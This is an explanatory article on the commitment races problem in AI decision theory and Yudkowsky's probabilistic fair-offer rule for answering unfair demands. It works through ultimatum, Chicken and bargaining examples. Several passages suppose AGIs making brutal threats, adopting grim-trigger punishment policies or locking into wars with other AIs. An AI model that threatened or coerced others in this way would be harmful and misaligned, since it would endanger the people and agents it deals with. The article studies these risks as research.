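# Yudkowsky's fair-offer reply to the commitment races problem

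## What a commitment race is

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who weigh only consequences fall into such races, commit before they have thought enough, and may lock in conflicts that ruin everyone involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who also works on decision theory, disagreed in the comments. In his view, these races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent, and a sane agent accepts an unfair demand only with a probability low enough to make the demand unprofitable.

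In this debate, an agent makes a commitment when it binds its own future behaviour in a way that others can learn about and that it will not undo. A vow does not influence others if the speaker can take it back or if nobody hears about it.

### Two games in which commitment pays

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10, with a responder. The responder either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. They play once. The table gives the proposer's payoff first.

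| Proposed split | Responder accepts | Responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer keeps $9 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |
| Proposer keeps $5 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| Proposer keeps $1 | $1, $9 | $0, $0 |

A player "best-responds" by taking the other player's behaviour as given and choosing whatever pays most. A responder who does this accepts $1 because it is more than nothing, and a proposer who foresees this offers $1. The proposer's advantage comes from the rules, which make the offer final.

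Now suppose the responder commits, before any offer, to refuse everything below $9, and the proposer knows it. The proposer can have $1 or nothing, so a proposer who best-responds hands over $9. The sum and the rules are the same as before, yet the large share has gone to the other player, simply because the responder had already committed when the proposer came to choose. (People in laboratory experiments are less pliable. They nearly always accept an even split, but they often refuse a low offer.)

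Chicken adds the possibility of a disaster. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver's best response is to go straight if the other driver is sure to swerve, and to swerve if the other is sure to go straight, since swerving then loses 1 and going straight loses 10. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window therefore wins, because the other driver will see that the car cannot turn and will swerve. If both throw out their wheels before either has looked, they crash.

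The economist Thomas Schelling analysed the tactic long before anyone applied it to AI. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he described a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling quoted the essay's central idea, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

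Schelling also saw this danger. He imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's limits, the first firm offer wins. But if they bargain by letter, and the oath binds from the moment of signing, they may each sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible positions, and a sale that both wanted does not happen. Schelling added that a party known to be unable to receive messages may have the advantage, since no message can deter that party from committing.

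### Why narrow consequentialists race

Most of the elements of Kokotajlo's problem are already there. He adds an account of which agents would race and how racing cuts their thinking short.

Kokotajlo calls the agents consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning that they choose entirely on the basis of the expected consequences of their actions. They therefore do not care about historical facts, such as whether somebody's malice produced their current options. He sets aside looser definitions that count obeying the moral law as a consequence, because they make everyone a consequentialist. If someone threatens to burn down a shop unless the owner pays, an owner who is a narrow consequentialist compares the expected consequences of paying and refusing. The fact that the other party set up this choice in order to get paid does not affect the comparison.

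Kokotajlo calls such agents both "bullies" and "cowards". They are bullies because they judge a threat by its expected consequences, like any other action, and so will make one whenever they think the victim might give in and will not retaliate. They are cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, however those incentives came about, and so give in to credible threats.

Reputation holds both tendencies in check much of the time. Even a narrow consequentialist will refuse to give a schoolyard bully lunch money if giving in today means more bullying tomorrow. But this restraint can fail when the stakes are high enough or the reputational effects are weak enough. *The Commitment Races problem* goes further, using the folk theorem, a result about repeated games, to argue that early commitment can be advantageous even when the parties meet repeatedly and reputation matters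 a lot. The theorem only partly supports this claim. It shows that very lopsided arrangements can be stable in a repeated game if each player expects punishment for departing from them. To conclude that the earlier committer gets to choose the arrangement, one must also assume that the other player learns of the commitment and adapts to it.

When two agents are each both a bully and a coward, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does. "First" refers to the order in which an agent learns about others and makes its own choices, which can differ from clock order. At any point in that sequence, a narrow consequentialist gives way to the commitments it has learned about so far. If one agent bound itself a year ago but its opponent has never heard of it, the opponent may still bind itself today to something incompatible. If the opponent instead predicts today that the agent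 will bind itself tomorrow, and backs down, then tomorrow's commitment came first because the opponent took it into account before choosing.

A commitment race can also give players a reason to stop thinking. A player can learn about an opponent's commitments by observing them or by working out what a sensible opponent would do. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) explains that even some reflection on a game's basic incentives gives a player information about the other side's strategy, which the player may come to regret having. In Chicken, a player who knows that the other will go straight does best to swerve. A player may therefore stop thinking and commit to going straight at once, in the hope that the other will notice and adapt.

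Each agent thus wants to learn more before doing anything drastic, but it also wants to commit before it learns something that would make it yield. Kokotajlo claims that the second motive leads agents to commit much earlier than would be best if they could all agree to wait, though he does not claim that it always outweighs the first.

In the Chicken table, two careful calculations can end in a crash. Let *p* be the probability a driver assigns to the other driver's swerving. Going straight is then worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, and swerving is worth −(1 − *p*), so going straight is better when *p* is above 0.9. A driver who is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve expects 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving, and so has good reason to throw out the wheel. If both drivers hold that belief, and neither learns of the other's decision in time, both lose 10. Both calculated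 correctly, but each was wrong about the other and had given up the chance to find out. If the crash were worse, a driver would need to be surer before going straight (more than 99.9 per cent sure if a crash meant losing 1,000). That makes blind commitment rarer among agents with realistic beliefs, but it doesn't stop an overconfident one.

The commitments need not be greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing bullying, but they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is and end up at war.

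### Updatelessness

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. Soto illustrates this with a coin toss. Someone tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $100. An ordinary agent updates on the result and keeps its money, so anyone who can predict this will give it nothing on tails. An updateless agent pays, even if it never swore an oath to do so, because it still follows the policy that was best before the toss.

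In bargaining, this disposition keeps other people's commitments from influencing an agent, which makes it a poor target for threats. Kokotajlo therefore thinks that narrow consequentialists have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as possible. He compares the change to making a whole bunch of commitments at once. A policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might meet, including which demands it will make, which it will refuse, and whom it will punish. An agent that goes updateless fixes all of this based on what it believes at that moment. If it then believes that most others will cave in, its policy will include threatening them. If it believes that some powerful agent has already committed to a demand, its policy may include giving way. It cannot change the policy later, even if it finds evidence that these beliefs were wrong.

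No real agent can see all the implications of what it knows, so it is hard to decide how much game theory to work through, and how many predictions about other agents to make, before committing. Kokotajlo considers the pressure to commit early especially strong in acausal bargaining, where agents that never communicate reach agreements by predicting one another's reasoning. Many others may be observing an agent's thoughts there and deciding accordingly, so the agent cannot bluff, and deliberating for long weakens its bargaining position. He credits the decision theory researchers Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with describing this case before him.

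An updateless agent can ask what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to and do that, but this does not end the race. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a 2023 post, accepts that if such an agent can make its updatelessness credible to others, which the post treats as a big assumption, it may avoid commitments that were bad only because it had overlooked some obvious alternative. The agent still has an incentive to avoid learning the other side's demand. If two updateless agents both ignore that information, they are back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, where each has reason to go straight to the extent that it expects the other to swerve, and they may have started from different expectations.

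### Would capable agents be so foolish?

Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that even a highly intelligent system might not foresee the crash in time to choose a better commitment. Early commitments are the ones that influence others, so the agent chooses early, when it may lack knowledge that it would have later, or even knowledge that people have now. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes the pot grow, or taking the larger share and ending the game. Both do better if the passing goes on for a long time, but each does best by stopping just before the other would. Similarly, all the agents would benefit from a long period of learning, but each benefits from cutting its own period short.

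A second objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Kokotajlo answers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, may find it much easier to commit than humans do. An AGI could alter its own code to adopt a "grim trigger", for instance, a policy of punishing a single offence for ever, whereas a person cannot form a lifelong resolve on a whim. He also expects AGIs to find it easier to make their commitments credible, especially where others can predict their reasoning directly. As an example of how weakness of will protects humans, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but could not bind herself to do it.

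Some of Kokotajlo's other reasons concern what restrains a bully. Some AGIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human is. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats could be more devastating, and partly because an AGI may not believe it lives among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He also points out that people do make terrible threats and fight ruinous wars, especially under anarchy, so behaving as well as humans would be a low standard.

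These are conjectures, and the strongest is the one about code. An agent that can rewrite itself can plausibly bind itself to a resolution, but the commitment gives it no leverage unless others can verify it. This ability is also a reason for caution, since an agent that cannot change its mind later has more to lose from a hasty choice.

One suggestion is that any AGI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments, and so be harmless. Kokotajlo replied that he hoped so but would not count on it. He labelled the post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and denied that disastrous commitments were the default outcome. In September 2020 he added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. When he first learned about updatelessness, he had resolved to be updateless from then on, but by the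 time he wrote the post he was glad that he had been unable to commit to it.

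## How Yudkowsky's rule answers an unfair demand

In his comment under *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky imagines himself as the proposer in the Ultimatum Game. The other player demands $6 of the $10 and vows that both will get nothing unless he offers it. Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, so he offers the $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and otherwise both get nothing. The other player then averages slightly less than the $5 they could have had for certain by asking for an even split.

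Committing earlier does not help the other player, because Yudkowsky's odds of accepting depend on the size of the demand and not on when the other player committed to it. The rule works only if he refuses every time the random draw goes against the demander, even though each refusal loses him the $4 he would have kept by giving in. If the other player expected him to relent at that point, demanding $6 would be profitable. So the rule suits an updateless agent, and it deters only those who can predict that the agent will stick to it.

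Yudkowsky adds no further punishment. He says he is not "locked into warfare" with those who demand $6, and he does not "invert their utility function", his term for working out what they most want to avoid in order to threaten them with it. He guesses that children in dath ilan, a society in his fiction, would learn to destroy anyone who does this, but without doing the same in return. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over slightly different ideas of bullying, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule, two agents who disagree by a dollar about how to split $10 lose at most about one deal in six.

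He supports this with an analogy to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky says he invented timeless decision theory, an early relative of updateless reasoning, because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who knew all about each other would have no choice but to defect. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races, especially when the argument concludes that the agent with less computing power wins.

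The analogy gives a reason to look for a better answer but does not supply one. Theorists later found agents that cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they know each other's algorithms. But mutual cooperation is an obvious target there, since both players prefer it to mutual defection. In the Ultimatum Game, a $9 split wastes no more money than a $5 split, so the players must also agree on who gets what. In the reference page *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system. In his comment, he likewise says only that he expects the correct version of the reasoning to cover all the cases.

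### The arithmetic

To state the rule for games in general, let *F* be the demander's payoff at the fair point, *X* the payoff it demands, and *D* its payoff in the disagreement outcome. If the other side accepts with probability *p*, the demander expects *pX* + (1 − *p*)*D*. That is less than *F* whenever

*p* < (*F* − *D*) / (*X* − *D*).

In the Ultimatum Game *D* is zero, so the limit on a demand for $6 is 5/6. The table applies the formula to three demands and compares the rule with two simpler policies. The demander's payoff comes first in each pair. The rule's figures are calculated at the limit, so an agent that stays just below it leaves the demander with slightly less than $5.

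| Demand | Accept with probability below | Fair-offer rule | Always accept | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 (83.3%) | $5.00, $3.33 | $6, $4 | $0, $0 |
| $7 | 5/7 (71.4%) | $5.00, $2.14 | $7, $3 | $0, $0 |
| $9 | 5/9 (55.6%) | $5.00, $0.56 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

Always accepting earns the most money once a demand has been made, but it invites demands for $9. Flatly refusing unfair demands deters them as well as the rule does, but *Ultimatum Game* points out that two agents whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent, $5 against $4.99, would both leave with nothing. Under the rule, the expected loss grows with the size of the disagreement, so a small one wastes little. The players expect $8.33 between them when the demand is $6, and $5.56 when it is $9.

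A responder who follows the rule does better than one who always accepts if the rule deters enough people from making unfair demands. If everyone demands $6 from a responder who always accepts, that responder gets $4 each time. A responder who follows the rule gets $5 from each person it deters and an average of about $3.33 from the rest, so it comes out ahead if it deters more than 40 per cent of them. Against demands for $9, it needs to deter more than 10 per cent.

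If the responder accepted a $6 demand with probability exactly 5/6, the demander would be indifferent between asking for $5 and asking for $6, which is why Yudkowsky says "slightly less". *Ultimatum Game* suggests raising the ratio to the power 1.01, so that the demander's expected payoff falls slightly as the demand grows. Demands for $6, $7 and $9 then have expected payoffs of about $4.99, $4.98 and $4.97.

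Other acceptance curves also deter unfair demands. Mikhail Samin (2024) extended the rule to other games in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, and a reader replied with a simpler rule, under which the responder accepts with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer still does best by offering half. But this responder accepts an offer of $4 only 40 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 83 per cent under Yudkowsky's rule, and an offer of $1 10 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 55 per cent. A responder using Yudkowsky's rule accepts about as often as possible without becoming exploitable.

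People reject unfair offers more often than the rule requires. In one set of experimental results that *Ultimatum Game* reports, responders accepted 79 per cent of $4 offers, 45 per cent of $3 offers and 20 per cent of $1 offers, so a proposer who tried to keep $9 could expect only $1.80. Responders who scored well on a test of whether people check their first intuitions were an exception. They accepted about 92 per cent of $4 offers, so a proposer who tried to keep $6 could expect $5.52, more than the $5 from an even split.

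### From fixed bargains to random refusals

The idea predates the debate about commitment races, and its first version did not use randomisation. Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In its example, two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Four rounds of mutual cooperation give (12, 12), which Yudkowsky takes to be fair, and four rounds of mutual defection give (8, 8).

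Now the other agent proposes to defect once while you cooperate throughout, for (9, 14). Accepting gives you 9 rather than 8, but an agent that accepts will find that everyone who reads its code offers it this bargain and nothing better. Even accepting (11, 13) would reward the other agent for skewing its idea of fairness. Yudkowsky proposed accepting something like (10, 11) instead. Both of you then do worse than at the fair point, and the other agent gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have received by dealing fairly. An agent could prepare a descending list of such bargains, say (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), and two agents who honestly disagree about fairness could agree on a bargain somewhere along their lists.

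Yudkowsky accepted this waste so that agents would have no incentive to lie about their utility functions. According to *Ultimatum Game*, he was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both remove that incentive and avoid all waste.

A commenter under the 2013 post later proposed something close to the randomised rule. If the other agent thinks (11, 13) is fair, you would accept that bargain with 80 per cent probability and otherwise fall back on (8, 8). The other agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, its fair payoff, and you expect 10.4. (The general formula gives the same limit, 4/5.) Someone objected that this was exploitable, because you lose by the disagreement and the other side does not. The commenter replied that you could leave the other side with slightly less than its fair payoff, which turns the proposal into the rule. By 2016 *Ultimatum Game*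 contained the full version, attributed to a suggestion Yudkowsky had made in private discussion.

Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) made the fixed-bargain version mathematically precise. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Garrabrant proved that if each player's fair set meets a certain continuity condition, the sets must overlap. The procedure then picks an outcome in the overlap where no player could do better, within the overlap, without another doing worse. In one example, each player claims a payoff of 1.1 and would leave the other 0.8, minus a small deduction for any shortfall from its own claim. Both end up with about 0.77. The proof guarantees that players with incompatible claims can still reach an outcome, but it doesn't specify what they should regard as exploitation.

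The best-known statement of the randomised rule is in *planecrash*, a long collaborative novel that Glowfic Wiki credits to two pen names, Iarwain (Yudkowsky) and lintamande. Children in dath ilan learn the rule by dividing twelve sweets. A child who is offered five, when six would be fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. A child who is offered four accepts with a probability slightly further below 6/8. The older children insist that this is not retaliation, since an unfair offer could be an honest mistake. In the next game, the children earn the sweets by solving a puzzle that is sometimes much harder for one of them. An even split is then no longer obviously fair, which makes honest mistakes likely. The children still roll dice and sometimes refuse offers, but the child who loses out knows that the refusal is not a punishment.

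*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an attempt to use a similar rule at work. Before a performance review, its author told a manager that the chance of staying with the company would be 100 per cent after the top rating, 90 after an average one, 70 after a poor one and 50 after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the author stayed. The author ran a risk analytics team, and a reader warned that the approach would permanently damage trust in most workplaces. It was not quite Yudkowsky's rule, because the author did not base the percentages on an estimate of what a low rating was worth to the manager.

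### What the rule has to know

The limit on *p* does not depend on the unit or zero point chosen for the demander's utility, both of which are arbitrary. Multiplying *F*, *X* and *D* by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ratio unchanged.

Finding the fair point is a separate problem. In a reply to *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), Alice and Bob are dividing some apples. Alice proposes an even split, and Bob objects that each apple is worth 2 units on his scale but 1 on hers. Bob could double every number on his scale without changing any of his choices, so the numbers can't be used to decide who should get more. The 2013 post concedes this and assumes a "magical" solution that gives the fair division.

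The 2026 post asks why a responder who vows to reject anything below $5 is not making a threat, given that the vow benefits the responder only if the proposer gives in. One answer is that random refusal lacks the spite of a flat no. The post accepts that random refusal is reasonable but still asks why it is not a threat. A vow to reject less than $5 has the same form as a vow to reject less than $9. The difference is that the first protects a fair share and the second tries to take more than one, so the rule cannot be used to distinguish defence from attack until somebody has specified the fair point.

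The responder must also know how much the demander values each payoff. The table treats each dollar as equally valuable. Suppose instead that the demander's utility grows with the square of the money, as it might for someone who badly needs more than $5. The fair share is then worth 25 and the demand 36, so the limit falls to 25/36, or 69 per cent. A responder who still accepted 83 per cent of the time would make the demand profitable. If utility grows with the square root of the money, the limit rises to 91 per cent, and a responder who accepts 83 per cent of the time refuses more often than necessary.

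The 2013 post points out that outside options matter for the same reason. If the demander can get $2 elsewhere when talks fail, and the fair payoff is still $5, refusal hurts the demander less, so the limit on the probability of accepting a $6 demand drops from 5/6 to 3/4.

Repeated offers are harder to handle. In the discussion of Samin's post, one reader noticed that a demander could open with an outrageous offer and, if refused, try a slightly better one, profiting whenever an unfair offer was accepted. Suppose the responder decides that after one refusal it will accept only fair offers. The demander can still ask for $9, get it about half the time, and propose an even split otherwise, for an average of about $7. Because a fair deal is still available after a refusal, the demander's disagreement payoff is $5, and the limit on the probability of accepting the $9 demand becomes (5 − 5)/(9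 − 5), which is zero. The suggested remedy was to always refuse early unfair offers and randomize only on the last one. But a better second offer may reflect new information rather than a trick, and the reader knew of no policy that allowed for this without being exploitable.

### Chicken and opponents that cannot respond

Samin applies the rule to a game of Chicken in which refusal could be catastrophic. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. Samin takes 2 as the fair payoff because the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an expected payoff of 2, the average of 5 and −1.

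Suppose the other driver commits to going straight. Then *F* is 2, *X* is 5 and *D* is −100, so the limit is 102/105, or about 97.1 per cent. Samin responds by swerving 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than 2.

The driver who follows the rule expects −0.97 − 3, or about −4. That is far better than the −100 from never swerving against such an opponent, but worse than the −1 from always swerving. If every opponent would go straight against a driver who always swerves, the rule does better on average only when it deters about half of them.

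Even if a crash had a payoff of −1,000, the yielding driver would still expect about −4, because the limit on swerving would rise to 99.7 per cent and crashes would be about a tenth as frequent. But the margin for error is narrow. With the original payoffs, swerving 98 per cent of the time instead of 97 raises the committed driver's expected payoff to 2.9, which makes the commitment worthwhile.

Nobody can calculate to that accuracy without good information about the opponent. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all. Someone with partial knowledge can give in with a probability low enough to be sure that the threat does not benefit the person making it. Following this advice literally could lead to large losses, since a driver in this game who never gives in loses 100 every time the other driver means it. The advice also applies only to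 real threats. A reader gave the example of a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The lender would do that anyway for its own benefit, and an owner who ignores the warning will lose the house.

Some opponents cannot respond to anything. Samin describes a stone with "Threat" written on it, which stands for a player whose behaviour is fixed and whose payoffs are known. He recommends treating it like any other demander, because otherwise people would send stones. *Ultimatum Game* makes the same argument about a robot programmed to reject anything below $9. The proposer should offer the robot $9 with at most 55 per cent probability, because if simple robots could reliably get $9, any agent able to rewrite itself would have a reason to become one.

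But readers of Samin's post objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. Samin agreed, provided that nobody had set it rolling in order to influence drivers. *Ultimatum Game* allows a similar exception: a farmer should not reject a field's harvest as an unfair offer. The exception is sensible, but it means that the responder must judge where a demand came from as well as how much is demanded. It also gives anyone who wants $9 a reason to make the demand look as if it had a natural cause.

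## Opponents who hold to a different idea of fairness

*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that go to war although neither is trying to cheat the other. Kokotajlo suggests that one AI might regard any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other might set its limit at the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard ways of dividing a gain that two parties can make only by agreeing.

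The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement outcome. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each side could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. It gives each side the same fraction of its own maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Neither solution depends on the units used to measure either side's utility.

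Suppose A can get up to 5 while B gets 10. Each unit A gets beyond 5 reduces B's payoff by 2, until A has 10 and B has nothing. If they make no deal, both get nothing. The Nash solution is (5, 10), with A's payoff first, because it gives the highest product of the two payoffs, 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. That maximum is 10 for both, so they should gain equally, and the best equal deal is about (6.67, 6.67).

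The two standards differ on whether deals that nobody will choose should affect what counts as fair. If a law ruled out every deal that gave A more than 6, the Nash solution would stay at (5, 10). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to about (5.45, 9.09), because A's best possible outcome would be worse. A can reasonably argue that giving up the chance of 10 is a real sacrifice, and B can reasonably reply that A was never going to get 10.

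If A judges fairness by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B by the Nash solution, each asks for more than the other thinks fair. If they swapped standards, A would ask for 5 and B for 6.67, leaving some of the gains unclaimed. Under the fair-offer rule, A accepts B's proposal of (5, 10) with a probability just under 2/3, which keeps B's expected payoff just below the 6.67 that A thinks fair. B accepts A's proposal of (6.67, 6.67) with a probability just under 3/4, which keeps A's expected payoff just below the 5 that B thinks fair.

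| What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Each flatly refuses the other's proposal | 0 | 0 |
| B proposes the Nash solution and A follows the rule | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| A proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows the rule | 5 | 5 |
| Each gets what the other thinks is its fair share | 5 | 6.67 |

Under Yudkowsky's rule, an honest disagreement about fairness ruins a third or a quarter of deals instead of all of them. This answers Kokotajlo's example well, provided that both AIs follow the rule and neither treats a refusal as an attack.

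The last row of the table is Stuart Armstrong's proposal in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. It is at least as good for both sides as either version of Yudkowsky's rule. But under it, A would lose nothing by making an inflated claim. If A decided that the fair deal was (8, 4), A would still get 5, while B would drop to 4, and A might one day meet somebody who agreed to the claim. The waste in Yudkowsky's rule is there to penalize such claims.

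A small disagreement can also grow if each side punishes the other for its punishments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes two sides who each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 per cent each, losing six points of the pie over claims that overlapped by two. If they destroyed a full point for every point of shortfall, the punishments would continue until the pie was gone. The fair-offer rule avoids this loop because a side that is refused does not refuse more often in response. With the same claims, it would waste about 4 per cent of the pie on average.

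### When some opponents give in

So far, the person making a demand has known how the other side would respond. Now suppose that a demander may meet many different agents and cannot tell them apart. A share *q* of them hand over $6 whenever somebody demands it. The rest follow the fair-offer rule and hold the demander to an average of $5 − *e*, where *e* is the penalty for asking too much. Demanding $6 beats asking for an even split when

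6*q* + (5 − *e*)(1 − *q*) > 5, which simplifies to *q* > *e* / (1 + *e*).

If the penalty is one cent, demanding $6 is profitable once about one agent in a hundred gives in. Yudkowsky's reference page on the Ultimatum Game suggests roughly that penalty, so its version of the rule deters people only if they expect almost nobody to concede.

If 20 per cent of agents concede, the others must make the penalty larger than 25 cents, which means accepting a $6 demand less than about 79 per cent of the time, instead of 83. A $9 demand requires a larger drop, from 56 per cent to 44, because the demander gains more from each agent who concedes. If more than five agents in nine would concede to a $9 demand, it is profitable even when all the others always refuse.

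A comment under the 2013 post, apparently by Yudkowsky since a later reply treats it as his, makes the same point without numbers. It describes a population in which most agents agree on a fair point but a few would accept a more lopsided one. The penalty must be steep enough that the few don't make it worthwhile for the others to adopt the lopsided standard. With no penalty, a single such agent would be enough to tempt the others. If two agents each adopted that standard in their own favour, they would destroy a great deal of value when they met.

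Yudkowsky's "slightly less than 5/6" is therefore right for a demander that knows it faces Yudkowsky. A demander that must choose before knowing whom it will face responds to its beliefs about the whole population. Suppose it thinks that 30 per cent of agents will concede and that the rest will hold it to $4.75. It expects about $5.13 from demanding $6, so it commits to that demand. If only 10 per cent in fact concede, it averages about $4.88 and would have done better to ask for $5.

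*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, by Anthony DiGiovanni, bases its argument on this difference between what looks best beforehand and what turns out best. DiGiovanni works on AI safety at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He argues that a demand was not necessarily foolish when it was made, even if everyone can see afterwards that the fight it led to was wasteful. An agent with extreme preferences, or with great confidence that others will back down, may think the gamble is worth taking. DiGiovanni doesn't expect such demands to be common, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He claims only that nobody can be confident that every powerful AI will judge the odds in the same way.

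It is also unclear whether refusing can influence someone who committed in ignorance. The 2025 post about the pie first argued that commitment races were easy to solve, since an agent can avoid simulating its opponents until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw. You could add an exception to your policy and yield to anyone who committed before they could have known about the exception. Since the exception did not influence them, yielding seems to encourage nobody, and you avoid a pointless loss. But then a blind commitment to an outrageous demand succeeds, as long as the person making it does not know that it will.

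A commenter replied that a refusal is directed at an agent's earlier decision to commit, even if the agent has since become as unresponsive as a rock. Agents might hide that they had turned themselves into rocks, but if many did, people would have good reason to suspect every rock. The post's author thought this might be right, because even a simple mind can perhaps anticipate some of the simpler reasoning inside a more complex one.

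The reply is strongest against agents who committed because they expected others to give in. If that expectation depends on what responders generally do, a habit of refusing will lower it and so reduce the number of such commitments. If an agent starts with a fixed belief that others are cowards, refusing won't change that agent, though it may still discourage imitators.

### Punishing somebody's idea of fairness

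An opponent can also use the rule's logic against the person who follows it. In the thread under Kokotajlo's post, a commenter, apparently Martín Soto, imagined a player who checks what you regard as fair and punishes you according to how far it is from their own view. The two policies then give each of you a reason to adopt the other's standard.

Suppose the other player sincerely believes that $6 for them and $4 for you is fair. When they propose it, you accept slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so they average slightly less than the $5 they would get by giving way to you. When you propose an even split, they accept slightly less than 4/5 of the time, so you average slightly less than the $4 you would get by giving way to them. Each of you would therefore average slightly more by giving way, but neither has more reason to do so than the other.

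The commenter described the choice as a bet on how the other player reasons. If the other player will adapt to your policy, you should pick one that shapes their incentives, but if they have already picked a policy expecting you to adapt, you may do better to adapt. Which case looks more likely depends on an agent's initial beliefs, and the commenter saw no reason to think that all superintelligent agents would start with compatible ones.

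Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would not play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher level wins $9. He expects sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to outdo the other. Against an opponent foolish enough to compete over levels, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level the opponent picked.

The commenter accepted that a superintelligence could behave this way, and that most conceivably might, but asked why it was likely. The principle that a policy should not reward attempts at greater sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, applied to bargaining methods rather than sums of money. An AI that believed most others were simulating it and adapting to what they saw would have a reason to be stubborn instead. The commenter added that it "sucks to be me who lost the $1", and that a more aggressive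 player might have found a few opponents who gave in.

The second complaint is more damaging. Yudkowsky himself would take $9 from an opponent who yields to stubbornness, so he agrees that stubbornness earns money from such opponents, who are the share *q* in the calculation above. He can reply that a smart agent would demand $9 only after recognising what kind of opponent it faced, but an agent in a commitment race has to choose before it knows this.

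### Do capable agents converge?

If all capable agents reasoned about bargaining in the same way and knew this about each other, they would make compatible demands and the commitment races problem would disappear. DiGiovanni suggested in the thread that the crux might be whether agents will converge like this, and thought there was a substantial probability that they won't. Well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in the standard thought experiments of decision theory.

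DiGiovanni pointed out that even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents who can read each other's programs have to settle which cooperative outcome they want. In the 2013 post, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2. A program could agree to cooperate only if it may defect on you slightly less than one time in three, as decided by a biased coin. If you accept, you average slightly more than 2, which still beats mutual defection, while the other side averages almost 3.67. In a symmetrical game like this, an even outcome is the obvious one to settle on, but in a lopsided game several outcomes may each look like the obvious fair one, as with A and B above.

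DiGiovanni argues in a 2023 post that a commitment to fair demands solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone makes it, or if the other side adapts to yours. You have no guarantee that the other side will adapt, since you have refused to adapt to them for fear of exploitation. Agents may not all make the same commitment either, because two who agree on the ideal decision theory might still model a negotiation differently, notice different evidence about their opponents, or use different shortcuts in their calculations. Experience won't necessarily lead them to the same approach, because the best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with. AIs that have met different opponents, or expect to, may learn different lessons.

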